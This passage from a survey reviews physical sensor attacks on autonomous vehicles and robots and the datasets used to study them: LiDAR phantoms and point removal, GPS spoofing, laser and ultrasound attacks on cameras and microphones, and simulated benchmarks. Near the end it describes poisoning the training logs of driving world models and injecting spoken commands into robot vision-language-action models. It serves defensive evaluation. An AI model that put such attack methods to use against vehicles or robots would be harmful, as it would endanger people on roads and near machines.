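In these high-speed tests a person was driving, so the attack couldn't affect the steering or brakes. For a closed-loop test, the team used a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. When the attack removed the inflatable car from the point cloud, the vehicle drove into it. In a separate test, a phantom wall made the vehicle stop. The removal test ran at up to 5 km/h to avoid damage, and the phantom test at up to 15 km/h, the most the site allowed. The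 team presents both as demonstrations and gives no success rate.

The study therefore has good evidence that an attack can hide a pedestrian at 60 km/h and that hiding an object can cause a collision, but it did not demonstrate both in the same run. The second result makes a high-speed collision plausible. Developers still have no record of how hard an attacked car would brake or whether another sensor would prevent a collision. The project's website has demonstration videos, but the paper does not announce a release of the raw point clouds.

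*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, reviews 121 papers. For each attack, it graphs how an error could pass from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to the vehicle's movement, including the conditions the error must meet at each step. A fake object has to be close to the car to cause hard braking directly, but spoofing one within 5 m of a modern LiDAR unit is still difficult when the detection software is robust. A moving fake object farther away might work better, because the prediction software could predict that it will move into the car's path.

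Two experts drew each graph separately and then agreed on a common version, and 15 other researchers gave feedback. The graphs are still expert judgements, and several of the overlooked attacks they point to are supported only by proofs of concept. Researchers could check them if they had recordings that included tracks, predictions and planned routes as well as point clouds.

### Making a robot lose its position

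Robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, software shifts and rotates each new point cloud until it fits the previous one or a stored map. It looks for the movement $T$ that minimises

$$\sum_i e(T p_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is a point in the new cloud and $e$ is the distance between that point, once moved, and its nearest match. False points add misleading terms to this sum. Removing points can be just as harmful if they were the only ones that fixed the robot's position in some direction. In a long corridor, for example, the side walls look the same all the way along, so a single doorway may be what tells the software how far the robot has travelled.

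*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) attacked a ground robot carrying a VLP-32c lidar from up to 50 m away. It tested three localization algorithms and measured how far the estimated path strayed from the attack-free path, using the root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
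| Adding points | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main result, errors of at least 4.2 m for all three algorithms, applies only to removing points. Even the smallest error in the table is large, since the team cites 0.29 m as enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 m on a motorway. Adding points was probably less effective because the equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 horizontal layers.

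These errors probably overstate what would happen at a random spot. The team used a method for choosing places where scan matching is vulnerable, and it limited the LiDAR unit's range to 50 m so that vulnerability would vary along the course. The robot also had no other sensor to correct its position. The paper reports one error for each combination of attack and algorithm, but not the number of runs or the spread, so it is hard to tell how much chance affected the results. The team released its code.

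In a follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) removed two of these advantages by pairing a VLP-16 with a motion sensor and working indoors, where walls and furniture give the software plenty to match. They also used a moving phantom wall instead of a stationary one. Nearly 100 per cent of attacks caused a position error of at least 3 m, the threshold for success, in KISS-ICP and two algorithms that the first study had not tested, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM.

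This percentage comes from 100 runs per recorded dataset, each with a different random seed or starting condition. The description suggests the team reran the localization software on the same recordings rather than carrying out 100 physical attacks. Reruns show that the result doesn't depend on chance within the software, but they don't measure how often the laser would hit its target on another day. The authors expect the attack to be less effective against newer LiDAR units that randomise their timing or use fingerprinting.

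The two studies can't show whether attacks improved between 2025 and 2026, because the sensor, the surroundings, two of the algorithms and the success measure all changed.

### Mistaking a gap for a car

Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, attacked LiDAR without a laser. They placed flat sheets on a road, and the sheets returned almost no light to the LiDAR unit. This left a gap in the point cloud, like the empty area behind a real object, and detection software reported a car there.

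The likely cause is the data used to train the software. KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, labels cars even if other objects hide them completely. Of its 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no LiDAR points and about 10 per cent contain ten or fewer. A model trained on these labels can learn to identify an empty patch of a certain shape as a car. The attack failed against versions of the software trained on two other datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, which label only objects that contain LiDAR points. It also became much less effective when the team relabelled KITTI in a similar way.

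For the physical attack, the team placed an Ouster OS1-64 lidar at five distances from a mirror sheet and recorded 50 frames at each. The detection model PointPillars reported a false car in 100 per cent of frames at 10 m and 98 per cent at 15 m, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 m. A second model, SECOND-IoU, reported one in 98 per cent of frames at 10 m and 12 per cent at 20 m, and in none at the other distances. The lidar wasn't moving, so the 50 frames from each distance are nearly identical, and the experiment is better described as five placements than as 250 trials.

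The team also tested three materials on five LiDAR units at distances of up to 14 m. It measured the removal rate as $1 - P_s/P_b$, where $P_s$ is the number of points recorded on the material and $P_b$ the number on bare asphalt. The mirror sheet removed an average of at least 96.5 per cent of points on every unit. An infrared-absorbing cloth removed 99.5 per cent on the VLP-16, but less than 10 per cent at most of the distances tested on three of the other units. Earlier researchers often tested their lasers only on the VLP-16, and testing the cloth the same way could easily have led to the false conclusion that it works on LiDAR in general.

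Kobayashi and colleagues released their code and the point clouds from all their experiments, including each material at each distance. Anyone can run a new detection model on these recordings to see whether it reports a false car, because the sheet's effect on the point cloud doesn't depend on the software that processes it. The recordings can't show how a different LiDAR unit would respond to the same sheet, or whether a car would brake.

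| Study | Sensor | Distance | Physical trials | Success measure | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, hidden pedestrian | Livox Horizon, Hesai AT128 | Up to 110 m, scored over the last 70 m | Four runs at each of six speeds | Pedestrian not detected | Videos |
| Sato and colleagues, self-driving vehicle | VLP-32c | Vehicle started 40 m away | – | Collision or false stop | Videos |
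| Nagata and colleagues (2025) | VLP-32c | Up to 50 m | – | Average position error | Code |
| Nagata and colleagues (2026) | VLP-16 and motion sensor | – | –, with 100 software runs per dataset | Position error of at least 3 m | – |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Ouster OS1-64 | 5 to 25 m | Five placements, 50 frames each | False car detected | Point clouds and code |

Measurements like these can be useful even without the raw recordings. The ATLAS benchmark, for example, bases its simulated attacks on removal rates measured on hardware.

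### Cameras, microphones and motion sensors

Many sensors respond to signals they weren't designed to measure. A microphone, for example, responds to a laser whose brightness varies in the right way. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2026) calls these weaknesses out-of-band vulnerabilities and divides them into two types. In an out-of-range attack, the signal is the kind the sensor is designed to measure but is too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound, which people can't hear, sent to a microphone. A cross-field attack uses a different kind of signal, such as sound that makes the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor vibrate.

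Their review leaves out laser spoofing of LiDAR because LiDAR is supposed to respond to laser light. But LiDAR can also have cross-field weaknesses. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference to manipulate its output. A dataset containing only laser attacks would not cover this kind of attack.

Xiao and colleagues rate how practical each attack is on four scales: how much the attacker must know about the sensor, the longest range anyone has demonstrated, the cost of the equipment and its size. The range scale runs from 10 cm or less to over 10 m, and the cost scale from over $10,000 to under $100.

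Ultrasonic attacks on microphones need no knowledge of the particular sensor, often use cheap equipment and have worked from about 20 m, though long-range equipment tends to be harder to carry. Handheld lasers costing under $100 have overwhelmed cameras and other optical sensors from more than 10 m, but keeping a laser on a distant sensor often requires a fixed mount. Lasers have also injected commands into microphones from 25 m.

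Motion sensors are harder to attack with sound. The attacker has to know the particular sensor's resonant frequency, and the amplifier can make the equipment difficult to move. The longest demonstrated range is 7.7 m. Attacks that send electromagnetic interference through the air generally have the shortest range, often no more than 10 cm, and much of their equipment is bulky or expensive.

These ratings are a reasonable guide to what an attacker could attempt, but not to how often an attempt would work. A method that worked once from 20 m gets the same range score as one that works every time from that distance. The best range and the smallest device may also come from different experiments. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack, which can make it seem more practical than it is.

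The research is also very uneven. The main table in the review groups attacks into 23 combinations of signal, sensor and mechanism. Ultrasonic attacks on microphones account for 13 papers, while 14 of the combinations have only one paper each. With a single paper, readers usually can't tell whether a weakness is general or specific to one laboratory's equipment. Far more kinds of sensor exist than researchers have attacked. The review cites a classification with over 350 categories, and names magnetometers and thermometers among the sensors that may be vulnerable to sound but are still untested.

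Microphones probably attract so much work because they are cheap, common in consumer devices and safe to test on a desk. Motion sensors may matter more for robots and vehicles. Data on microphone attacks does little to help a drone developer, because a drone relies on a motion sensor to stay level, and its low-level controller may use the readings 400 times a second.

### Shared recordings of satellite signals

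A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The format of civilian GPS signals is public, and the basic signal has no protection against imitation. A spoofer transmits copies with slightly altered timing, and a receiver that locks on to them calculates a false position or time.

In 2012 Humphreys, Bhatti and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published *The Texas Spoofing Test Battery* (TEXBAT), a set of recorded GPS spoofing attacks. It originally had six, four on a stationary receiver and two on a receiver in a moving vehicle, and the laboratory later added two more. Some attacks shift the receiver's clock and others its position. The false signal is much stronger than the real one in some attacks and closely matched to it in others, which are harder to notice. The team combined genuine recorded signals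 with the spoofer's output through cables, so it didn't have to broadcast false GPS signals. The recordings are free to download.

TEXBAT stores the radio signal almost as it arrives from the antenna, before a receiver has interpreted it. Each recording has 25 million samples per second, and each sample is two 16-bit numbers, which comes to 100 megabytes per second, or 42 gigabytes for seven minutes. A researcher can feed the samples into receiver software, or convert them back into a radio signal and send it through a cable to a commercial receiver. Either way, the receiver being tested has to process the attack, so the recordings can test receivers that didn't exist in 2012.

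LiDAR has no close equivalent to a recording of raw GPS signals. GPS receivers from every manufacturer use the same satellite signals, but each LiDAR unit emits its own pulses and checks the echoes in its own way. A point cloud contains only the echoes that the unit accepted, so it can't show whether a unit with better fingerprinting would have rejected the false ones. Recording the light itself would be much harder than recording a radio signal, and the recording would still contain echoes of one unit's pulses.

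TEXBAT's raw radio recordings cover only one GPS frequency band and come from a single antenna, so they can't be used to test receivers that compare several antennas to find a signal's direction. Like other fixed recordings, they also can't show what the antenna would have received if the false position had made the vehicle turn. Because so many researchers have used the same few recordings, a new detector may do well on TEXBAT because its developers tuned it to these attacks.

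Jammertest, an annual trial on the Norwegian island of Andøya, fills some of these gaps. Norwegian public bodies, including the communications authority and the roads administration, transmit jamming and spoofing signals over the air in a remote area. Participants bring their own receivers, cars and drones. The trial gives them a legal way to test outdoors, where most laboratories are banned from transmitting these signals, and it exposes many devices to the same attack at the same time. Reflections, antennas and vehicle movement affect the results, as they would in a real attack.

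Jammertest's organisers publish their transmission plans, which participants can match with their own logs to label when each attack began and ended. But the participants own their measurements, and a company has little reason to publish a log that shows its product failing.

### Repeating an attack on another device

A recording of a successful attack can show that the attack is physically possible on that device in those conditions. This may be enough for a safety engineer to justify a defence. The recording is only weak evidence about other devices. It also isn't evidence of how common the attack is, because the researchers chose the target and the moment.

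Sato and colleagues measured large differences between devices. Ordinary high-frequency removal hid a pedestrian almost perfectly from the Livox Horizon. The same attack removed at most about 20 per cent of points in a laboratory test on the Hesai AT128 and XT32, which both have fingerprinting. The modified attack removed 100 per cent of points on the AT128 and 96 per cent on the XT32 within a 20-degree sector. When the team widened the sector to 60 degrees, the figures fell to 90 and 38 per cent.

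However, fingerprinting didn't always help. The ordinary attack also worked on the Livox Mid-360, which has a simpler form of fingerprinting. A buyer therefore couldn't rely on a data sheet that only lists the feature, and a dataset would have to name the exact sensor model.

Recording the sensor's model may not be enough. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors can give inaccurate readings when mounted at certain places on a circuit board, because the whole assembly resonates. The same sensor could therefore be vulnerable to sound in one drone and not in another. A useful record would also have to describe the mounting and casing, details that few manufacturers publish.

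*A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examines the prerequisites for sensor attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles, partly because developers often doubt that the attacks work under real conditions. If a paper leaves out a prerequisite, a team that fails to repeat the attack can't easily tell whether the new device resists it or whether they used the wrong distance, angle or signal strength.

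Publishing failed attempts along with successful ones would help to separate these explanations. Kobayashi and colleagues' release is valuable partly because it includes the distances at which their attack did nothing and the materials that barely affected some units. The full set shows that PointPillars reported no false car at 5 or 20 m. A developer who had only the recordings from 10 and 15 m might think that the sheet works at any distance.

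## Attack data produced in simulation

Hardware recordings show what an attack did to one device in one place. To produce more examples, researchers simulate attacks in software. They can edit recordings of real drives, stage attacks in a driving or robot simulator, or use a learned model to generate video of hostile scenes. These methods don't require a laser or a closed road, but the results reflect only the physics that someone programmed or that the model learned from its training data.

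### Pasting a phantom vehicle into a real drive

ATLAS, the LiDAR benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, edits recorded Waymo drives in which each vehicle has a labelled box around it. The team cut out the LiDAR points inside these boxes and kept them as a library of vehicle patterns. A pattern from a real car has gaps where something blocked the laser, and fewer points if the car was far away. A computer-generated car would lack these details unless someone modelled them.

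To make a phantom, the software picks a pattern, rotates it by up to about 11 degrees and places it on the ground 15 to 20 m ahead of the car and up to 3 m to either side. The attack has three strengths, with 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points. Even the strongest is modest compared with the 4,200 points that laser equipment cited by Zhang and colleagues can inject. A phantom that moves with the car keeps its starting offset. The software places a stationary phantom at the chosen offset from the car's position in the last frame of the attack, so a moving car drives towards it throughout the attack.

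Pasting alone would produce impossible scans, with a phantom visible through a lorry parked in front of it. ATLAS avoids this with ray casting, which means following each laser beam outwards to work out what the sensor would see. The software divides the view into 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 vertical ones, making 169,664 rays, and assigns every real and false point to a ray. It then compares distances along each ray:

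- If the false point lies behind every real point, the software deletes the false point.
- If the false point is the nearest, the software deletes the real points behind it. One time in a hundred, it keeps the closest of them as a second echo, because some LiDAR units report two echoes per pulse.
- If the false point lies between two real points, the software keeps the nearer real point and deletes the farther one.

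For example, if a lorry is 12 m away along a ray, a phantom point at 17 m on that ray disappears. If the nearest real surface on the ray is the road at 25 m, the phantom point replaces the road point.

These rules treat the phantom as a solid object, but a real attacker creates it with pulses of light. Some LiDAR units report the strongest echo instead of the nearest, so a powerful false pulse could add a point behind a lorry and erase part of the lorry from the scan. ATLAS leaves out this kind of attack.

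### Deleting points at measured rates

In removal attacks, the sector that tracks the hidden vehicle is 10 to 60 degrees wide, and its width determines what share of the points disappears. The chance that the attack occurs in a given frame depends on the vehicle's distance. Both the removal rates and these chances come from the hardware tests by Sato and colleagues.

The measured rates make ATLAS more realistic than guessed rates would, but they come from sensors other than the one that recorded the drives. At 20 and 60 degrees, they match the results for the Hesai AT128. The Hesai XT32 lost far fewer points at 60 degrees, so a benchmark based on it would have been much milder. ATLAS also deletes points without leaving noise, whereas the real attack leaves scattered noise where the object was. A detector could learn to recognise that noise or mistake it for something else.

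### 468,000 frames from 65 minutes of driving

ATLAS has 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, at 10 frames per second. It applies twelve attack settings to every drive. Six add a phantom, at three strengths in each of two kinds of position, and the other six are removals of different widths.

$$195 \times 20 \times 10 = 39{,}000 \text{ frames}$$

$$39{,}000 \times 12 = 468{,}000 \text{ frames}$$

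The first total amounts to 65 minutes of driving. The second counts those minutes twelve times.

Each version alternates 32 clean frames with 32 attacked ones. A 200-frame drive therefore has 96 attacked frames, in three blocks, and 104 clean ones. All twelve versions follow the same schedule, so their clean frames are identical. About 243,000 of the 468,000 frames are twelve copies of about 20,000 clean frames. The other 225,000 are scheduled for an attack, although some removal attacks lose their target or don't trigger.

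Successive frames in a block mostly show the same phantom or the same hidden vehicle. Counting blocks instead of frames gives $195 \times 3 \times 12 = 7{,}020$ attacks, still a large number compared with any hardware study. But these attacks cover only 195 drives, one sensor setup and two attack families.

Testing two detectors on exactly the same attacks makes them easier to compare, but the number of drives matters most for estimating how often a phantom would fool a detector on a new road. If we treat each drive as one observation, a success rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of plus or minus about 7 percentage points. Treating all 18,720 attacked frames in one version as independent would shrink the margin to 0.7 points, which is far too optimistic.

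Zhang and colleagues released the code that generates ATLAS. Running it on drives recorded in another city with a different LiDAR unit would add more variety than running a thirteenth attack setting on the same drives. The ray directions and removal rates would have to change to suit the new sensor.

### Results for nine detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors, some of which process one LiDAR frame at a time while others combine several. The table gives each detector's ordinary accuracy on Waymo's 100-point scale, followed by attack success rates. The injection column is for the hardest fixed-location setting, with 500 to 1,000 points.

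| Detector | Frames used | Accuracy without attack | Injection | 20-degree removal | 60-degree removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
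| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Phantoms fooled MSF-8f more often (0.54) than CenterPoint (0.32). Removal over a 60-degree sector, however, succeeded more often against CenterPoint (0.77) than against PTT (0.50). This is one of the milder removal settings because it leaves a tenth of the points, and a good detector can often still find the vehicle. Removal over a 20-degree sector left no points and almost always succeeded.

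Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better ordinary accuracy withstand removal better but are more vulnerable to phantoms. The number of frames a detector uses seems to fit the results better than its accuracy does. DSVT is nearly as accurate as MSF-8f, but it uses one frame and its results are close to those of the other single-frame detectors. CenterFormer and CenterPoint-4f have almost the same accuracy, yet CenterPoint-4f, which uses four frames, is clearly weaker against phantoms and stronger against removal. The nine results also aren't fully independent, because both versions of MSF and PTT use CenterPoint-4f as their first stage.

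The scoring rule could also explain part of the pattern. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the target's box by at least 0.7, and accurate detectors tend to draw tighter boxes. A tight box counts as a successful attack if it surrounds a phantom, but as a failed one if it surrounds a vehicle with few remaining points. A less accurate detector might draw a loose box around the phantom, which ATLAS would count as resistance even though a car might brake for that box too. Repeating the analysis with a lower threshold would show how much the rule affects the results.

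The phantoms barely change ordinary accuracy scores. Under the hardest fixed-location injection, the score of MSF-8f fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, although it detected more than half the phantoms as real vehicles. The drop is small because each phantom is one addition to a street full of real vehicles, and half the frames contain no phantom. A developer who added attacks to a test set but kept the usual score could easily miss the problem. Filtering out low-confidence detections would not remove the problem, because in most settings at least a fifth of the detected phantoms had a confidence above 0.7.

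CenterPoint-4f evidently relies mainly on the newest of its four frames. In the alternating blocks, the attack's success rate under 40-degree removal was about 0.47 on the first attacked frame and about 0.9 once all four frames were attacked. It dropped to about 0.15 as soon as the newest frame was clean, even though the other three were still attacked.

Zhang and colleagues list a comparison with real attack hardware as future work. Until someone does it, the ranking of detectors holds only for simulated attacks.

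### Whether training teaches detectors to accept phantoms

A common training practice may explain why phantoms work so well. Developers give a detector more examples by copying vehicles from some scans and pasting them into others, a technique called ground-truth sampling. The pasted vehicles can appear in ways that a real scan would not allow, such as where a wall should hide them, and the detector learns to find them anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this practice resembles an injection attack so closely that it trains detectors to accept injected objects.

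They also hypothesized that memory spreads the damage, with false points from one frame affecting the next. To distinguish between the two hypotheses, they built a module that predicts which areas around the car should contain objects and filters the scan before detection starts. They added it to PHiM, which processes a scan in slices. The module predicts from other slices of the same scan, so errors from earlier scans can't build up in it.

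The module reduced the success of removal attacks in all six settings, by up to 4.6 percentage points. But injection attacks became more successful in five of the six settings, with an average change of 2.4 points across all six. Zhang and colleagues argue that a build-up of errors over time is unlikely to explain the increase, which makes the pasting practice the more plausible cause.

This is weak support for the hypothesis. The module also raised PHiM's ordinary accuracy from 49.0 to 54.3, so it may have helped the detector find more vehicles of every kind, including phantoms. The test used one detector and a twentieth of the training data. Ruling out a build-up of errors in this module is also little evidence about MSF or PTT, which do combine information over time. The direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted vehicles and attack both versions, which would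 take computing time but no new attack data.

### Editing camera and satellite-navigation records

Researchers can edit recordings from other sensors in the same way, usually with less physical modelling. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a camera and a LiDAR unit at the same time, using KITTI driving recordings. A script pastes an object into the image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR file. The team chose this method because a full simulation would have required modelling both an infrared laser and electromagnetic interference. The edited files can be used to test whether software that combines the two sensors accepts a phantom object that appears in both, but not whether an attacker could produce two matching signals at the right moment, which may be the hardest part of a real attack.

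*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) uses drives recorded by the Honda Research Institute. The team altered the recorded positions in several ways, for example to make a stationary car appear to move. They ran each type of attack five times per dataset, with random sizes, durations and start times. The recordings also include sensor readings taken from the car's internal network 100 times a second, which a detector can compare with the false positions.

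Editing positions does not simulate the radio signal or the receiver. In a real attack, the signal might become unusually strong, or the receiver might briefly lose its position as it switches to the false signal. A detector trained on edited positions would not learn to recognize these clues, which the TEXBAT recordings contain.

### Driving and robot simulators

In a simulator, unlike in a recording, the car can brake for a phantom object, and the software can compute what happens next, including to the car behind. The physics depends on the simulator and on anything the researchers add to it.

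Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used measurements from a real attack to build a simulated one. They placed mirrors beside a road so that a car's LiDAR beams bounced off the mirror, hit another surface and returned the same way. The LiDAR unit assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it records an object behind the mirror. The team drove past mirrors of three sizes at three angles, at about 8 km/h, and fitted formulas to the recordings. The number of false points, for example, follows

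$$N = c_0\,A^{\beta}\cos^{\gamma}(\theta)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\mu(\theta))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $A$ is the mirror's area, $\theta$ its angle and $d$ its distance from the LiDAR unit. The phantom has the most points at distance $\mu$ and thins out on either side, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data.

In the CARLA simulator, the team's software calculates $d$ for each frame, decides at random whether the phantom appears, and scatters $N$ points around its predicted centre. In the simulated drives, a car travelling at over 25 km/h stopped within about a second and the car behind hit it. In a physical test at 8 km/h, the driving software also stopped a real vehicle for the phantom, but the collision happened only in simulation.

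A scattered cluster of points can make driving software brake in simulation, but it is a poor copy of a real scan. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) point out in *MirrorGuard* that the cluster does not follow the sensor's beams, does not model the brightness of each return, and leaves in place the real points that the mirror should hide. CARLA can't fix these problems by itself because its ray casting does not simulate mirror reflections.

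To simulate a mirror's effect on LiDAR, Bouferroum and colleagues added a second, virtual unit at the mirror image of the real one's position. Their software keeps only the virtual unit's beams that pass through the area of the mirror, places their points where the real unit would record them, and deletes any points the mirror would block. In an indoor check with a real mirror, the points measured around the phantom it created were a median of 6 cm from the nearest simulated point.

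The team still had to use real recordings to set the phantom's brightness, and made its returns 0.14 times as bright as the reflected surface would normally be. When they raised this factor to 0.30, the share of phantom points that their defence removed fell from 98.7 to 81.6 per cent. An error in one physical constant could therefore make a defence look considerably better or worse than it is.

The resulting dataset has 133 attack drives and 19,168 attack scans, all from one junction in one simulated town. The team also ran 20 drives in which complete driving software faced the attack with no defense, and the vehicle stopped every time. They ran ten of these drives at each of two mirror angles and varied only the software's start-up timing within each group. The drives are therefore good evidence that the result is repeatable at that junction, but almost no evidence about what would happen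 at others.

Bouferroum and colleagues also found that, despite this realism, the data wasn't sufficient for training. Five detectors trained on the simulated scans found at least 96.6 per cent of phantom points in new simulated drives. But on real recordings, more than 97 per cent of the points they removed were genuine. One of these designs did very well after training on real recordings from the same site, so the simulated data was probably a larger problem than the design.

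Weather is another gap. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, simulated phantom attacks at four rain levels, with two LiDAR units and at distances from 10 to 24 m, using a simulator called MAVS. They describe the strength of a returning pulse as

$$P = \frac{\rho}{z^2}\,e^{-2\alpha z}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01\,R^{0.6},$$

where $\rho$ is the surface's reflectivity, $z$ its distance in metres and $R$ the rainfall in millimetres per hour. According to this formula, heavy rain of 30 mm per hour leaves about 5 per cent of the clear-weather signal at 20 m.

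At 10 to 14 m, 20 or fewer false points produced a high-confidence phantom in every simulated scene, regardless of rain. At 20 to 24 m in heavy rain, no phantom reached high confidence on the lower-resolution unit. Each range covers five distances and all success rates are multiples of 20 per cent, so each rate is probably based on five scenes.

MAVS doesn't model wet roads. A film of water reflects the laser light away from the sensor like a mirror, so the road surface disappears from the point cloud. Some defences look for the shadow that a solid object should cast on the ground, and in earlier wet-road experiments by Capraru and colleagues, these defences failed at distances of about 10 m or more. The team left defences out of its simulation because tests without wet roads would not have shown their main weakness.

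Robot simulators have similar limits. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (Phadke, 2025) used CoppeliaSim, a general robot simulator, to generate LiDAR data and examine false points. It listed sensor noise and environmental realism as limitations. Other researchers have simulated camera and microphone attacks on robot arms. In those simulations, the crude contact shapes described earlier also make it hard to predict whether an attacked arm would drop or break something.

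### World models that generate video

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to a machine's actions. *BadDreamer* (2026) explains that driving world models often turn sensor data into short codes called tokens, then predict the next tokens from past ones and the car's actions. Some produce realistic video. Like a simulator, these can show what a camera would see after the car brakes, but nobody has to build the street or write the physics by hand.

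*Challenger* (2025) generates video from several camera views in which another vehicle drives in a way that endangers the car under test. Four driving models performed significantly worse on these videos. The attack consists entirely of the other vehicle's movements, and the cameras work normally, so the videos provide more examples of dangerous situations but none of spoofed sensor readings.

For robots, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests with Veo, Google's video model. The researchers edited images of a tabletop to include hazards, then generated video of what a robot's policy would do. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. The team recreated the scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour there too. This is encouraging evidence that the predicted dangers were real, but the team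 checked only those scenes, so the tests can't show how many dangers the video model missed. None of the scenes involved an attacker, although someone could set up a similar one on purpose.

Generated video leaves out everything that a camera doesn't record. It can show a gripper touching a hand but not how hard the gripper presses, and it contains no LiDAR returns, radio signals or motor commands. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues describe 14 representative models and don't list LiDAR as an input for any of them. Ordinary driving footage also contains few examples of laser attacks on cameras, so a model trained on it has little basis for predicting the glare. Researchers could add the glare to the generated frames afterwards, but they would need the same measurements as they do to add it to real recordings.

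World models can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Liu and colleagues warn that a generated future can look plausible but be physically unsafe, and that small errors can grow as a model predicts further ahead. An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) presents an attack that alters the map and object boxes guiding a driving world model. The generated scene changes while the image quality stays high, so someone checking the video by eye could easily approve it. In *BadDreamer*, the attacker instead poisons the driving logs used for training. Liu and colleagues point out that a single compromised generator could then produce many bad training examples and pass the fault on to robots whose developers never handled the original poisoned data.

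## Whether simulated attacks match attacks on real machines

Simulated attack data is useful to a developer if it predicts what would happen to a real machine. Checking this requires running the same attack in simulation and on the machine, which few teams have done. In the most detailed comparison, on a robot arm, simulation missed most of the camera attacks that worked on the hardware. By contrast, nearly all the traffic-sign attacks in a test on commercial cars failed, although they had worked in earlier research.

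### Four possible outcomes

| | Works on the real machine | Fails on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Works in simulation** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Fails in simulation** | Missed attack | Correctly dismissed |

Two rates follow from this table. If $a$ is the number of correct warnings, $b$ the number of false alarms and $c$ the number of missed attacks, then

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

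The catch rate is the share of real attacks that also work in simulation. If it is low, a developer will think a robot is safer than it is. Precision is the share of attacks that work in simulation and also work on real machines, out of all those that work in simulation. When precision is low, the developer will spend time defending against attacks that don't work on the real robot.

Simulated tests cannot reveal attacks that depend on physics the simulator doesn't model. For example, a mirror attack would have no effect in CARLA without the reflections that Bouferroum and colleagues added.

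Most studies can't provide a catch rate, meaning the share of attacks that work on real machines that simulation also identifies. Hardware trials are expensive, so a team usually tests only the attacks that did best in simulation. These trials can show that some of those attacks fail on real machines, but they can't show whether attacks that failed in simulation would have worked.

Suppose a team simulates 1,000 attacks and 200 of them work. It tries 20 of those 200 on a real robot and 18 work, which suggests that about 180 of the 200 would. It then tries 20 of the 800 attacks that failed in simulation, and 4 work, which suggests that about 160 of the 800 would. The simulation therefore found only about 180 of the 340 attacks that would work on the robot, or 53 per cent. For this reason, a few hardware trials of attacks that failed in simulation can be more useful than further trials of attacks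 that succeeded.

### Eight sensor attacks on a robot arm

*Phantom Menace* (Lu et al., AAAI 2026) tested the same eight attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones, in simulation and on a real robot arm. The tests on the arm included the attacks that had little effect in simulation.

| Attack | What happens to the sensor | How the team simulated it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | A bright laser saturates the camera | Blended a recorded laser pattern into each image |
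| Light projection | A projector adds a false image to the scene or lens | Overlaid a recorded projection |
| Laser colour strip | A flickering laser leaves coloured bands, because the camera reads its rows one after another | Added a coloured band |
| EM colour strip | Electromagnetic interference makes the camera lose rows, which upsets its colour decoding | Changed the colours in horizontal stripes |
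| EM truncation | Interference makes the camera stitch parts of images together wrongly | Removed a band of rows and repeated the bottom of the image |
| Ultrasound blur | Ultrasound makes the image stabiliser correct for movement that isn't happening | Blurred the image along a calculated path |
| Voice denial of service | Ultrasonic noise drowns out the spoken instruction | Replaced the instruction with "None" |
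| Voice spoofing | A laser or ultrasound adds words that nobody nearby hears | Added a command not to move |

The team tested four VLAs: OpenVLA, its later version OpenVLA-OFT, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, pi0 and pi0-fast. The simulated tests used Libero, a robot-arm simulator with four suites of tasks that vary the positions of objects, the objects themselves, the goal, or the length of the task. Each camera attack had a weak, a medium and a strong setting.

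Lu and colleagues ran the physical tests on a Franka Panda arm, using attack settings they had found through simulation. The only task was to pick up a block and place it elsewhere, and they ran each model ten times per attack. The table compares pi0's results on the arm with its average success across the four simulated suites under the strong attacks.

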